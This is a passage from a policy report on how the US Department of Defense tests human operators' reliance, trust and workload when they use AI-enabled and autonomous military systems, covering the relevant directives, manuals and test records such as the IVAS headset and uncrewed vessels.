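Reliance also changes with workload, the demand that a task places on a person. Suppose a crew sees 100 vehicles in fifty quiet minutes and another 100 in the next ten, and the aid is wrong about ten vehicles in each period. The crew catches eight of those errors in the quiet period and two in the busy one. It catches half the errors over the whole hour, but that average hides the drop from 80% to 20%.

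Accepting more of the aid's answers in the busy period may be the best the crew can do if checking one vehicle means that three others go by unseen. But commanders should know that they are depending almost entirely on the algorithm during those ten minutes.

Tests also need quiet periods. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a 2025 paper on human-computer interaction (HCI), Babaei, Dingler and colleagues describe a view of mental workload in which people perform poorly when it is either too low or too high. A test schedule that packs as many vehicles as possible into each hour of range time can show only the effects of overload.

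The kind of work matters as well as the amount. Babaei and colleagues explain multiple resource theory, which holds that two tasks interfere more if they draw on the same mental resource. A driver can listen to directions more easily than read them, because reading competes with watching the road. A real attack would probably bring both more vehicles on the screen and more radio calls. If testers create a busy period by adding only vehicles, they may get a different result than if they add radio calls.

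### Engineers, golden crews and beginners

The law requires typical military users in operational tests, but the easiest people to get are often the engineers who built the system and the crews that have practiced with it most. Engineers know which images confuse the aid, so testing with them would show better-calibrated trust than ordinary crews could achieve. Engineers might also do worse than soldiers at the rest of the job, such as following two radio channels in a moving vehicle.

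A "golden crew" is hand-picked and has usually had extra practice. It is likely to make the system look better than it is, but it can also hide a benefit. If a golden crew identifies 97 percent of vehicles correctly by eye, an aid that is 90 percent accurate adds little, and testers may conclude that it isn't worth buying. A typical crew that gets 80 percent right by eye could gain a lot from it.

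Testing only average crews isn't enough, because units contain both beginners and veterans, who may misuse a system in different ways. Suppose beginners accept 70 percent of the aid's wrong answers and veterans accept 30 percent. If 60 percent of users are beginners, the rate in the field will be about 54 percent, but a test with only veterans would give 30 percent. Testers should also report the two groups separately, because beginners may need a better training course that would waste veterans' time.

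Experience doesn't always help. A veteran may stop checking the aid after months of right answers, while a beginner still looks at every vehicle because everything is new. Experience with the job is also different from experience with the aid. A sergeant who has identified vehicles for fifteen years may have used the aid for only an afternoon, while a private just out of the new course may have used it for weeks. A good sample would include both kinds of soldier.

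Testing beginners and veterans, by day and at night, in busy and quiet periods, already involves eight combinations of conditions. DOT&E has issued several memoranda on this problem. Guidance from 2010 covers design of experiments, a set of statistical methods for varying several conditions at once so that testers can separate their effects. A 2013 memorandum deals with flawed applications of those methods.

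### Asking operators whether they trust the system

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a nine-item questionnaire for operators. Scores run from 1 to 7, with higher scores indicating more trust. Four items concern understanding, such as whether the operator understands the system's limitations. The other five concern performance, such as whether the system performs consistently and whether its responses rarely surprise the operator.

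TOAST takes little time and records what operators believe about the system, but not whether those beliefs are true. The operator who thought that a classifier could return "I don't know" might have strongly agreed that he understood its limitations, and scored higher than a colleague who was aware of the gaps in her understanding.

Porter and Fealing tested whether TOAST scores match what people do. They recruited 294 online workers to sort pictures of bullets and empty casings in an imaginary factory. An automated aid called Helper was right 90 percent of the time for half the participants and 60 percent for the other half. Some read an explanation of how their version worked, and others read a text of similar length that didn't explain it. In the first phase, participants could let Helper sort each object or press the space bar and sort it themselves after a one-second delay. Most military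 tests don't allow this choice.

Trust fell in this phase among people with the 60 percent version and stayed about the same among those with the 90 percent version. People with the worse version also did the task by hand more often, so reliance followed performance to some extent. On average, a participant's reliance took about 15 decisions to settle, although 43 percent of participants were steady from the start and 12 percent never settled. A military test that gives each crew ten of the aid's answers may therefore end before some crews' reliance has settled.

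In the second phase, participants chose whether to sort the next four objects themselves or leave them to Helper, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each mistake. The share who chose to sort by hand rose from 56 percent at the lowest penalty to about two-thirds at the highest. Trust now fell by about the same amount in both groups, although neither version of Helper had become less accurate. Porter and Fealing suggest that trust may have fallen because participants could no longer change their minds after each decision. If so, a drop in TOAST scores during a test could come from the rules for using a system rather than from its software.

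Final TOAST scores had essentially no correlation with reliance in the second phase (r = -0.03). This is weaker evidence against the questionnaire than it seems, because the study measured reliance by how steeply a person's choices changed as the penalty rose. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both have a slope of zero, even if one trusted it completely and the other not at all. Still, the result gives testers no reason to think that a crew's TOAST score will predict how the crew reacts when mistakes carry a larger penalty.

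The participants weren't soldiers, and none could earn more than two dollars. Another 120 people quit before the end, mostly from the group that had to read the explanation, so those who stayed may have been unusually patient.

### A two-step test at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a more military task and compares respondents at the US Military Academy with the general public. Respondents first practiced identifying aircraft five times, with clear images, no time pressure and immediate feedback, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person. They then went through ten scenarios in random order. They identified the aircraft, saw a recommendation from a supposed team member, described as either an AI or a human analyst, and confirmed or changed their answer. The recommendation could be right or wrong, with high or low confidence. In the control condition, respondents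 were told that their team couldn't reach them, and they couldn't revise their answers.

Military testers could borrow the practice of recording a crew's answer before it sees the aid's, which separates reliance from agreement. Crew B accepted 98 percent of the aid's right answers, but it may have reached most of them on its own. If it would have been right about 930 vehicles unaided, the aid added only 12 correct answers. Testers could also vary the aid's displayed confidence separately from its correctness. A crew that follows confident advice whether it is right or wrong is relying on the confidence display, and will be only as well calibrated as the display is.

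The two-step procedure differs from a gunner's task, however, because a gunner in a vehicle would usually see the aid's answer at the same moment as the target. The researchers also reminded respondents of their first answer, and people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to switch. Ten scenarios are too few to measure one person's calibration, since each combination of right or wrong and high or low confidence comes up only a few times. The design is better for comparing groups, such as cadets and civilians, or crews with two versions of a display.

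### The NASA Task Load Index

The most popular workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which researchers developed for aerospace in the 1970s and 1980s. It covers six dimensions: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. This makes it more informative than asking whether the job was hard, because two displays could get the same overall score even though one frustrates crews and the other rushes them.

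The index records how demanding the operator found the task, usually after it is over. It doesn't show when the demand was highest or whether the operator made good decisions. Wojton and colleagues mention validated single-question scales. Testers could use one every ten minutes to find the busy periods, but this would interrupt the crew.

There are also doubts about the index itself. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) gives it 38 percent on a checklist of good practice in developing scales. The index gets credit for defining workload and explaining where its items came from, but not for trying the initial set on ten people per item. Babaei and colleagues cite an earlier review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. In their own experiment with the index and a newer questionnaire, they found little evidence that the two agreed or that either was sensitive to the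 differences that matter to researchers.

The experiment used an ordinary computer task, so its findings may not apply to a crew under simulated attack, where differences in workload are probably larger. Even so, if crews give the same ratings with and without an aid, testers should consider both that the workload may be the same and that the index may have missed a difference.

Babaei and colleagues also discuss whether mental workload is a single thing that different instruments can measure. If it is, questionnaire scores, heart rate and performance on a second task should change together, but several studies have found that they don't. If workload isn't a single thing, a score on the index only summarizes people's answers to it. Testers could still use the index to compare two displays with the same crews, but they couldn't treat it as interchangeable with another questionnaire or an eye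 tracker.

DOT&E keeps a repository of validated scales so that programs don't have to write their own. Validating a scale means checking whether its items belong together and whether it relates to other measures as it should. But a scale that worked for one group and task may not work for another, and all of these scales depend on operators noticing and reporting their own state.

### Measuring the team

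In a briefing they prepared at IDA for DOT&E, Wojton and colleagues go beyond questionnaires. They sort measures of the human, the machine and the whole team into three categories: capability (what a team brings to the test), interaction (how its members work together) and performance (what results). The measures of the human include reliance, trust, workload and error rates.

Wojton and colleagues give the example of a search-and-rescue team in a collapsed building. A drone finds survivors, a robot carries them out and a human medic treats them. The researchers argue that testers can't identify a team's vulnerabilities from mission outcomes alone, because one member may perform poorly without harming the result. For instance, the medic might ignore three of the drone's reports that happen to be false alarms.

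Some of their measures would be useful even for a simple aid. "Workload transfer" covers tasks that move from one team member to another, which could show whether an aid saves the gunner work or passes it to the driver. "Intervention" is how much teammates interrupt or affect one another's actions. They cite research in which some intervention improved performance and too much hurt it, so a high count of overruled answers is not good or bad in itself.

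The briefing defines dozens of measures and cites research on them, but a tester still has to decide how to count a particular crew's interventions and how many are too many. Its team measures are only for machines that pursue a goal and coordinate with people. Wojton and colleagues think existing methods work well for people using tools, and the yes-or-no vehicle aid is a tool by their definition. For Crew A and Crew B, testers could get most of what they need from a list of the vehicles, the aid's answers and the crews' decisions.

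## Which systems the rules bind

Whether a program must test operators depends on how binding each document is and which systems it covers. Directive 3000.09 binds the whole department but applies only to weapons. The CDAO's HSI framework could help with almost any AI system, but it is not mandatory.

### "Will", "must" and "may"

The Department of Defense's directive uses "will" to state most of its duties. For instance, weapons "will go through" realistic testing. The 2012 version used "shall", and Human Rights Watch criticized the change because "shall" indicates a legal obligation, while "will" suggests only that something is certain to happen. A Pentagon official replied at a January 2023 briefing that the change wasn't intentional. The drafters were following the department's style guide, which forbids "shall".

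That answer is plausible, and the directive still assigns its duties to named officials. But it uses a stronger verb, "must," for the approvals that some autonomous weapons need. A program manager who wanted to skip an operational test might argue that "will" is less binding, though nothing in the directive makes such tests optional.

Human Rights Watch also found a change that probably matters more. The 2012 procedures sought to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimize failures, while the 2023 version says testing and training "will provide sufficient confidence" that they are. The phrase "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the new text and never in the old. The new standard is arguably more realistic, since no trial can ensure that every crew will catch every error. But someone has to decide how much confidence is sufficient, and the directive doesn't specify whether,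 for example, eight successful crews would be enough.

Under the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, operational tests of an AI model by itself "may include" checks of its learning algorithm and its performance during training. Tests of the model inside the complete system "must include" an evaluation of how it interacts with the human-machine team. A program therefore has some freedom in how it tests a target recognizer alone, but it must also evaluate how the recognizer works with the gunner.

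The CDAO's HSI framework states that it isn't binding policy, so a program could ignore all thirteen of its concepts without breaking a rule. The less binding documents give more detail about operators. The directive requires an understandable interface, the manual lists eight things to evaluate, and the framework explains how to measure them. A program can still make the advice binding on itself. If its test strategy includes measuring what pilots believe about a detector, and DOT&E approves that strategy, the program has committed to the measurement.

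The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft defense bill would write the directive's review process into law, along with criteria for testing. Systems would have to let operators supervise them and intervene, switch to manual control if something fails, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Most of these requirements concern the equipment, but testers could try several of them with a crew, for example by timing how long a gunner takes to regain manual control.

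### Exceptions, exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

For programs on the oversight list, DOT&E approves exceptions to the Department of Defense's manual. The manual names no one who can approve them for other programs, so on a strict reading those programs can't get an exception. In practice, a service might decide for itself how closely to follow the manual.

The directive allows a waiver only of senior review. In cases of urgent military need, any of four top officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to grant one. The testing section still applies, so if the review of a new autonomous munition is waived, the program must still run realistic operational tests and provide an understandable interface, and the service must still certify that it has trained the operators. But no group of top officials has to verify that the program has demonstrated human judgment. The directive sets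 no expiry date for a waiver and doesn't require a review afterward.

Four kinds of weapon don't need senior review in the first place:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects such as missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against such objects
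- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

These exemptions may cover many systems. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so it is hard to tell whether that has changed.

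The first exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, even if the weapon can do more. Tan's article in Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defense company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to engage each target. If so, the military can field the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, without senior review.

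The operator's decision is then the reason for the exemption, yet no top official has to verify that the decision is a real check. A crew that accepts 70 percent of an aid's wrong answers would provide a weak check. The directive requires combatant commanders to get approval before using or modifying exempt weapons in ways that go beyond the exemption. That would stop a commander from switching off the operator's approval step without permission, but an operator could still press "approve" every time.

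### What the directive and the manual leave out

The Department of Defense's directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapon systems. It also excludes mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Some of these exclusions are easy to defend, since an ordinary artillery shell doesn't select targets, but others have little to do with how much a person decides. A mine explodes without anyone choosing the particular victim, and the directive wouldn't cover an AI agent that selected computer networks to attack, however serious the damage.

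Manual 5000.101 applies much more broadly, to every acquisition pathway, secret programs, and unusual cases such as missile defense. It defines an AI-enabled system as any software, hardware, tool or other system that runs at least partly on AI, so a system doesn't have to be armed. But the manual doesn't apply to generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from the results of its own choices) or "other advanced types of AI", and it doesn't explain what makes a type advanced.

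Yet the same manual requires test plans to account for "hallucinations", which its glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. The drafters evidently had generative AI in mind for at least part of the text. A program could cite the exclusion to justify skipping the manual's operator measures for a chatbot, and a reviewer could object by pointing to the hallucination clause. The program would probably have the stronger argument, because the exclusion defines the manual's scope.

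Both sets of exclusions come from the latest known versions of the directive (January 2023) and the manual (December 2024). If an acquisition program buys a system that neither document covers, Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.100 still call for operational tests with typical users and for measures of usability, workload and trust. The program doesn't have to follow the more specific list for AI, which includes whether users can predict what the system will do and recognize when it misbehaves.

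### Five cases

The table assumes that an acquisition program buys each system and that the first four systems use supervised learning, in which a model trains on labeled examples.

| System | Operator tests required | Only advised | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that picks targets from a class | Operational tests with typical users; the manual's human-machine evaluation and teaming strategy; demonstration of human judgment at senior review, unless waived | CDAO measures of understanding, reliance and workload | How loosely an operator can describe a group of targets before the weapon is the one selecting them |
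| Recognizer that cues a gunner | The same, without senior review | The same CDAO measures | Whether a recognizer on a separate device is still part of the weapon |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | Operational tests and the manual's human-machine evaluation and teaming strategy; nothing under the directive | CDAO measures; the autonomy guidebook's tests of changes in control | Whether the directive applies when the drone finds targets for another platform's weapons |
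| Software that ranks targets for a staff | The same as for the drone; the directive's rules only if the software is part of a weapon system | CDAO measures | Whether it is part of a weapon system |
| Language model that drafts operational plans | General operational tests and HSI measures only | CDAO measures | Whether choosing targets in a draft plan brings it under the directive |

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but not a particular model of tank. An operator who sends the munition after any tank of one model hasn't selected the targets, so the weapon is autonomous and needs senior review. A weapon doesn't have to use AI to count as autonomous. As Tan notes, Israel's Harpy drone, which has hunted radars since the early 1990s, arguably meets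 the Pentagon's definition.

Tan also describes a harder case, in which reconnaissance finds a formation of tanks and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it twenty minutes later. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether that breaks the link to the operator's original decision. Testers could at least measure how often the drones hit tanks the operator did not mean to target. If ten tanks scatter among five of the same model from another unit, testers can ask the operator beforehand which tanks are the targets and then count hits on the other five.

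The recognizer is the clearest case because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon explicitly includes weapons that cue potential targets to an operator. The gunner still chooses what to shoot, so the program needs no senior review, but the testing, interface and training requirements apply.

A surveillance drone falls outside the directive until someone arms it. Human Rights Watch notes a criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. The 2023 text arguably addresses this with more detailed rules on modified systems. But results from crews who used the unarmed version wouldn't automatically apply to the armed one, because a crew that is good at following a truck on video may still be bad at deciding in ten seconds whether to fire at it.

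### When targeting software counts as a weapon

Suppose software reads sensor reports overnight and ranks 300 candidate targets. In the morning, four staff officers have time to examine the top 30. They reject some, approve the rest and send the coordinates to missile crews.

The ranking software does much the same job as the gunner's recognizer, since both direct a person's attention to possible targets. The directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets" among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons, but it applies only to weapon systems. The recognizer is built into an armed vehicle, whereas the ranking software runs on computers at a headquarters and fires nothing. The directive relies on the Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms to define "weapon system," so its own text doesn't settle whether the software counts as part of the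 missiles it helps to aim.

Whether the directive covers the software could reasonably depend on what happens after an officer approves a target. If the approval sends coordinates straight to a launcher, the software, the officer and the launcher work together much as the recognizer, the gunner and the gun do. If another planning team checks the list and chooses the weapons, the software is less directly connected to the weapons. But the directive doesn't make this distinction, and a program could change the result by adding or removing one step.

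The classification has a limited effect on operator testing. If the software counted as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the directive's testing section would apply, the interface would have to be understandable to trained operators, and the service would have to certify their training. The program still wouldn't need senior review. Manual 5000.101 requires a human-machine evaluation under either classification, as long as the software uses a kind of AI the manual covers.

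That condition could exclude a lot. If a language model reads the reports and writes a summary for each target, that part is generative AI. The software might instead rank targets with a formula that programmers wrote by hand, such as ten points for a launcher and five for being within 20 kilometers. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook treats such rule-based programs as "just software" that needs no special test methods. The code may not need them, but officers could trust a formula's ranking just as blindly as a neural network's.

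CSIS argued in a 2026 analysis that targeting software that commands munitions should count as an autonomous weapon under the directive if it can select and engage targets by itself. CSIS notes that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, regardless of what it is made of. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs drones can select targets, and CSIS expects it to work without an operator soon. The pressure to allow this is strong because a strike by a single small drone in Ukraine typically involves three to six people, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

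Under that definition, the staff's ranking software still wouldn't qualify, because the officers approve each target. But CSIS also wants the directive to cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This far broader wording would include the ranking software, and perhaps a program that schedules ammunition deliveries.

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal, but there are good arguments against going that far. In their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn don't count software that only recommends targets as a weapon. Some of the directive's requirements also fit such software badly. For example, a requirement to end an engagement when a weapon leaves its assigned area can't apply to software that only produces a ranked list. And if nearly every military program counted as a weapon, reviewers would have less time for the munitions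 that choose their own targets. Tan prefers to clarify the existing definitions, though he accepts that networks of platforms could be hard to cover with rules that focus on the individual weapon.

CSIS is right about where the mistakes can happen. If six of the top 30 candidates are wrong and the officers catch four, the missile crews receive two bad sets of coordinates. The missiles may hit exactly where the crews aimed them, so testing the missiles alone would not reveal the errors. The officers also never see the other 270 candidates, so a real launcher that the software ranks 200th may survive. Testers can find both problems only by studying the software and the staff together. They could place the same false target fifth on one staff's list and twenty-fifth on another's, and see whether a high rank makes officers less likely to reject it.

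The Pentagon could address this with a narrower change that doesn't classify the software as an autonomous weapon. It could apply the directive's interface, training and testing rules to any software that proposes specific targets for attack, and reserve senior review for systems that can attack without further approval. Software that schedules ammunition would remain exempt, and officers who approve targets from a screen at headquarters would get much the same protection as a gunner.

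### Generative AI

The language model in the fifth case might draft a plan that sends a convoy over a bridge and invent the bridge's weight limit. The important test is whether the staff notices the error. Testers could put one such error in each of several drafts, record how many the officers find, and compare how long the officers take to check a draft with how long they take to write a plan themselves.

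As of early December 2026, no binding Pentagon rule seems to specifically require a test of whether a staff can catch a language model's mistakes. The manual excludes generative AI until test procedures mature, and the Department of Defense's AI guidebook leaves it to future editions. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved the newest related procedure, guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on September 8. That guidance deals with using AI to develop software, which is a different problem.

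The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (September 2024) examined tools for testing military AI and concluded that metrics and datasets for generative AI need further study. Testers also have to balance results on several tasks whose goals may conflict. For example, an update might make a planning model's plans more complete but so long that officers stop checking the details. The classifier in the school-bus example was easier to score because each label was either right or wrong.

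*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from staff at the CDAO and two research organizations, would let programs start before anyone has agreed on standard measures. It suggests that each program make explicit claims about its system and collect evidence for them. The main claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes, within a defined scope and without unacceptable risk. Where needed, programs would also document how they will keep generative AI within bounds. For the planning model, one claim might be that officers find at least nine of ten invented facts before a plan leaves the headquarters. The proposal isn't policy, and it leaves many details open, including which methods to use to assess risk.

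The gap could also affect weapons. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, the Arms Control Association reports. Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. If a program put a language model in such a weapon, the directive would still require realistic tests, as well as senior review unless the deputy secretary waived it. But the manual's exclusion would apply to the model, so the program could argue that it didn't have to evaluate whether operators can predict what the model will do or notice when it goes wrong.

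## How far programs test operators in practice

A program that tested its operators the way the Pentagon's guidance recommends would produce four kinds of evidence:

- a test strategy that includes a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming
- trials with typical crews
- measurements of how much the crews relied on the system and how hard they had to work
- a verdict on how well the crews and the system did the job together

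A comparison with crews who use their old equipment would make the verdict much more useful, although Manual 5000.101 doesn't require one.

No AI-enabled or autonomous program seems to have published all four. The fullest public account of a test with operators is about an Army headset, which did badly and may have contained little AI. For most other programs, outsiders can't tell whether testers ignored the operators or measured them and kept the results private.

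Most of the trials described here also took place before DOT&E issued the manual in December 2024. They show what programs tend to do, but they aren't evidence that any program broke the manual's rules.

### When results are missing

The Army canceled an assessment of its headset in April 2025, so it has no results to publish. The Marine Corps tested an uncrewed boat that launches munitions, but the detailed results are in a classified report. DOT&E's public articles on programs are short, often two or three pages, so testers may have measured a crew's workload even if the article mentions only hits and breakdowns.

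DOT&E lists the titles and dates of its reports. The list for fiscal 2024 includes a January 2024 report on the early fielding of the MQ-4C Triton, a Navy surveillance drone. A title shows that DOT&E evaluated a system, but not whether anyone counted the operators' mistakes.

Programs generally don't publish their test strategies, which would be the best place to look for teaming plans. DOT&E approved 28 strategies in fiscal 2025 and rejected one because the program hadn't set aside enough resources to check its simulations. The CDAO, which has better access to such documents than outsiders do, has written that HSI is "often an afterthought" in test strategies. Newer strategies may be better, since the manual now requires a teaming evaluation strategy for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

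Finding out which programs DOT&E oversees has also become harder. The annual reports include the oversight list as an appendix, but DOT&E's web page for the current list, *T&E Oversight List* (2026), now links to a version that only military access card holders can open. If a program disappears from the annual report, a reader without a card may have to wait months to learn whether it left oversight or had nothing to report.

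### Two years of DOT&E reports

The two latest annual reports, for fiscal 2024 and 2025, have no article on Maven Smart System, the military's best-known AI targeting software, or on Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. They also have no separate article on the Army's aided target recognition, which marks possible targets for a crew, although an article on a vehicle could cover the software inside it.

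In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for the previous year lists 18 adequate tests out of 28. These figures cover all kinds of weapons, and DOT&E doesn't break them down by whether a system used AI or whether the problems with testing involved operators.

DOT&E's reasons are more informative. In fiscal 2025, tests fell short because programs fielded equipment before any operational test, tested versions that differed from the fielded ones, collected too little data or couldn't create realistic conditions on the range. DOT&E also lists five common conditions it attached when approving strategies and plans, and none of them concerns operators. The year before, its points about test plans included realistic users and how testers administer surveys. The plans may have improved since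 then, DOT&E may have raised fewer points because it had fewer staff, or it may just have chosen different examples.

DOT&E's verdicts on suitability can reflect operator training. In fiscal 2025, it rated only three of 13 systems suitable, compared with 77 of 159 over the previous nine years. Shortfalls among the other ten included training, reliability, availability and safety. But ten of the year's 28 evaluation reports lacked enough data for a full verdict on effectiveness, suitability or survivability, usually because the program was still at an early stage. Those reports gave neither a complete verdict on the equipped unit nor a separate one on its operators.

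Raymond O'Toole, then acting director of DOT&E, wrote in its *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) that dedicated operational tests alone can't adequately cover the complexity of software and AI models. He wanted testers to collect data from training, large exercises and even real operations as well. That would let them observe people using these systems for far more hours, but a training exercise rarely includes a planted error or a comparison group unless a tester has asked for one.

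### The IVAS headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was a headset that Microsoft developed for the infantry. It showed soldiers navigation aids, data from the rest of their unit, and thermal and low-light images. DOT&E's description of it doesn't mention AI, but the Army's testing of it is a useful model because, like many AI aids, the headset changed what soldiers saw before they decided whether to shoot.

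DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, from the fiscal 2022 annual report, describes the main trial of the IVAS headset. In May and June 2022, an infantry company at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its usual equipment. Soldiers also fired on three ranges, individually, in pairs and as squads. They fired by day and by night, with and without the headset.

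The company was more successful in its missions with its existing equipment than with the headset. On the range for pairs, soldiers with the headset hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headaches, nausea or eyestrain. They also complained that they had trouble shooting and couldn't distinguish friend from foe.

With only three missions, differences in weather or mission order could have affected the result. The shooting results agree with it, which makes this less worrying. DOT&E's article gives no hit rates and leaves the details to a separate report from October 2022, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference was.

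This trial tested the headset with typical users, compared it with existing equipment, and assessed how well soldiers performed with the headset. It also measured whether soldiers accepted the headset, and they preferred their old night-vision devices. Acceptance is only partial evidence about reliance. The article gives no results for mental workload.

An earlier trial, in March 2022, shows why testing components isn't enough. The developers had worked on display quality, but the improvement varied from one headset to another, and it didn't make soldiers more satisfied with the sensors or better at detecting and recognizing the enemy. The same change might have looked like progress in a laboratory test of the display.

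The Army got this evidence late. In December 2020, about a year and a half before the company's missions, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment had authorized it to buy up to 10,000 headsets. A 2022 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army could spend up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers might not want to use, or might not use as intended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*.

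Microsoft then developed a new version, IVAS 1.2. In its fiscal 2024 article of the same title, DOT&E describes several events where soldiers tried prototypes. At one in August 2024, two infantry squads at Joint Base Lewis-McChord tested whether the new shape worked with their weapons and whether the sensors met requirements. The program office ran these events, and DOT&E observed them but didn't count them as operational tests. The events could help engineers fix the headset, but they weren't meant to show how a unit would fight with it.

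In April 2025, when the operational assessment was due, the Army approved the transfer of Microsoft's contract to Anduril, canceled the assessment and stopped testing and producing the headset, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2025 article. GAO later concluded that version 1.2 hadn't adequately addressed the problems users had reported with earlier versions. The Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* names two of those problems, poor performance in low light and added weight on the helmet. Seck reports in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* that about 10,000 headsets will stay in storage after an investment of nearly $2 billion.

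The 2022 operator trial helped by making the Army change its plans to equip more than 100,000 soldiers, but a similar trial before the purchase would have been much more useful. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require assessments of user acceptance for the successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command. Congress should also ask for the comparison with existing equipment, because soldiers could like a headset that makes them slower.

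### Uncrewed aircraft

The MQ-25 Stingray is an uncrewed tanker that will refuel other aircraft from the Navy's carriers. Its pilots work at consoles in a ground station, so their job depends at least as much on the station's screens and controls as on the aircraft.

In December 2022, the Navy chose to base its MQ-25 production decision on an early assessment that used flights from 2019 to 2021. DOT&E's *MQ-25® Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* explains why DOT&E found this inadequate. Boeing had owned, operated and paid for the prototype, which differed from the later design in its structure, fuel system and communications. Boeing had also flown it from its own ground station, while the fleet will use one with Lockheed Martin consoles, so the flights didn't test the fleet's operators on the equipment they will use. DOT&E hadn't observed the flights, and the Navy hadn't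 intended them as an operational assessment when they took place.

DOT&E approved a new test strategy in November 2025. As of its March 2026 report, it hadn't approved any operational test plan and lacked the data to evaluate the aircraft. It wants an assessment with aircraft that aren't prototypes, including flights from a carrier. The new strategy may well include a plan for measuring the pilots' workload, but the Navy hasn't published it.

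The Army's launched effects are small drones that a helicopter releases in flight. The first ones are meant to act as decoys or find and report enemy threats. They can operate as a swarm and redistribute tasks when one is lost. DOT&E's *Future Unmanned Aircraft System*, which covers fiscal 2024, describes them as carrying out missions "without requiring direct intervention" from a human operator. People still plan the missions and can give the drones new tasks from a laptop.

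The Army had scheduled an operational demonstration for the summer of 2024 but canceled it because of unspecified problems with the system. DOT&E hadn't approved a test strategy and couldn't assess the drones. In September 2024, a vendor-led test showed that a drone could launch from a helicopter, accept a new task from the control software in flight, and land itself. The test didn't show whether an operator in a noisy helicopter could follow several drones and notice when they had divided the work badly.

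The Army rescheduled the demonstration for July to September 2026, and no results seem to be public. It has also held a user test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. *U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground supports milestone user test of launched effects*, a release from the military's media service, DVIDS, describes the drones tested there as expendable "wolfpacks" that can make first contact with an enemy in place of soldiers. It is unclear whether testers measured how well the users directed a pack.

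### Uncrewed vessels

In fiscal 2023, the Marine Corps tested five prototypes of its Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel, a boat that can wait in a patrol area and launch loitering munitions. According to DOT&E's *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)*, the boats could direct themselves to a patrol area, fire at simulated targets and maneuver safely around other vessels.

These findings all concern the boat. The people who supervised the boats and controlled the munitions must have had a lot to do, but the public article doesn't cover how they performed. DOT&E put further observations on effectiveness and suitability in a classified report in May 2024, and these may well cover operators. The test wasn't meant to determine effectiveness or suitability, and the Marine Corps has since ended the prototype program. It plans to start again in fiscal 2027.

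In 2023, the Navy tested its Overlord prototypes, large vessels that can sail without a crew, in the Pacific with safety personnel on board. The personnel intervened to disable the vessels 13 times, the program manager said in Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy*.

The count alone doesn't show whether the software needs work or the safety personnel trusted it too little. It also leaves out the times when somebody should have intervened and didn't. Someone on deck can see and hear things that a remote operator can't, so remote operators might not catch the same 13 problems. The Navy could test whether they would by replaying the recordings to them.

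Another Navy milestone was purely mechanical. *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024), a release from NAVSEA, the command that builds the Navy's ships, reports that an engine system ran for 720 hours without stopping. An uncrewed ship needs engines that can run for a month with no mechanic on board. This test didn't involve operators, though the headline could suggest that the Navy had finished testing the vessels.

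### The 2023 study of Air Force testing

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found in 2023 that the Department of the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for acquiring, testing and sustaining AI. One speaker told the committee, speaking of this type of testing, "We are not classically trained to do this." An official from DOT&E, which had no formal AI guidance at the time, said that the Pentagon was "not where we need to be" even with machine learning.

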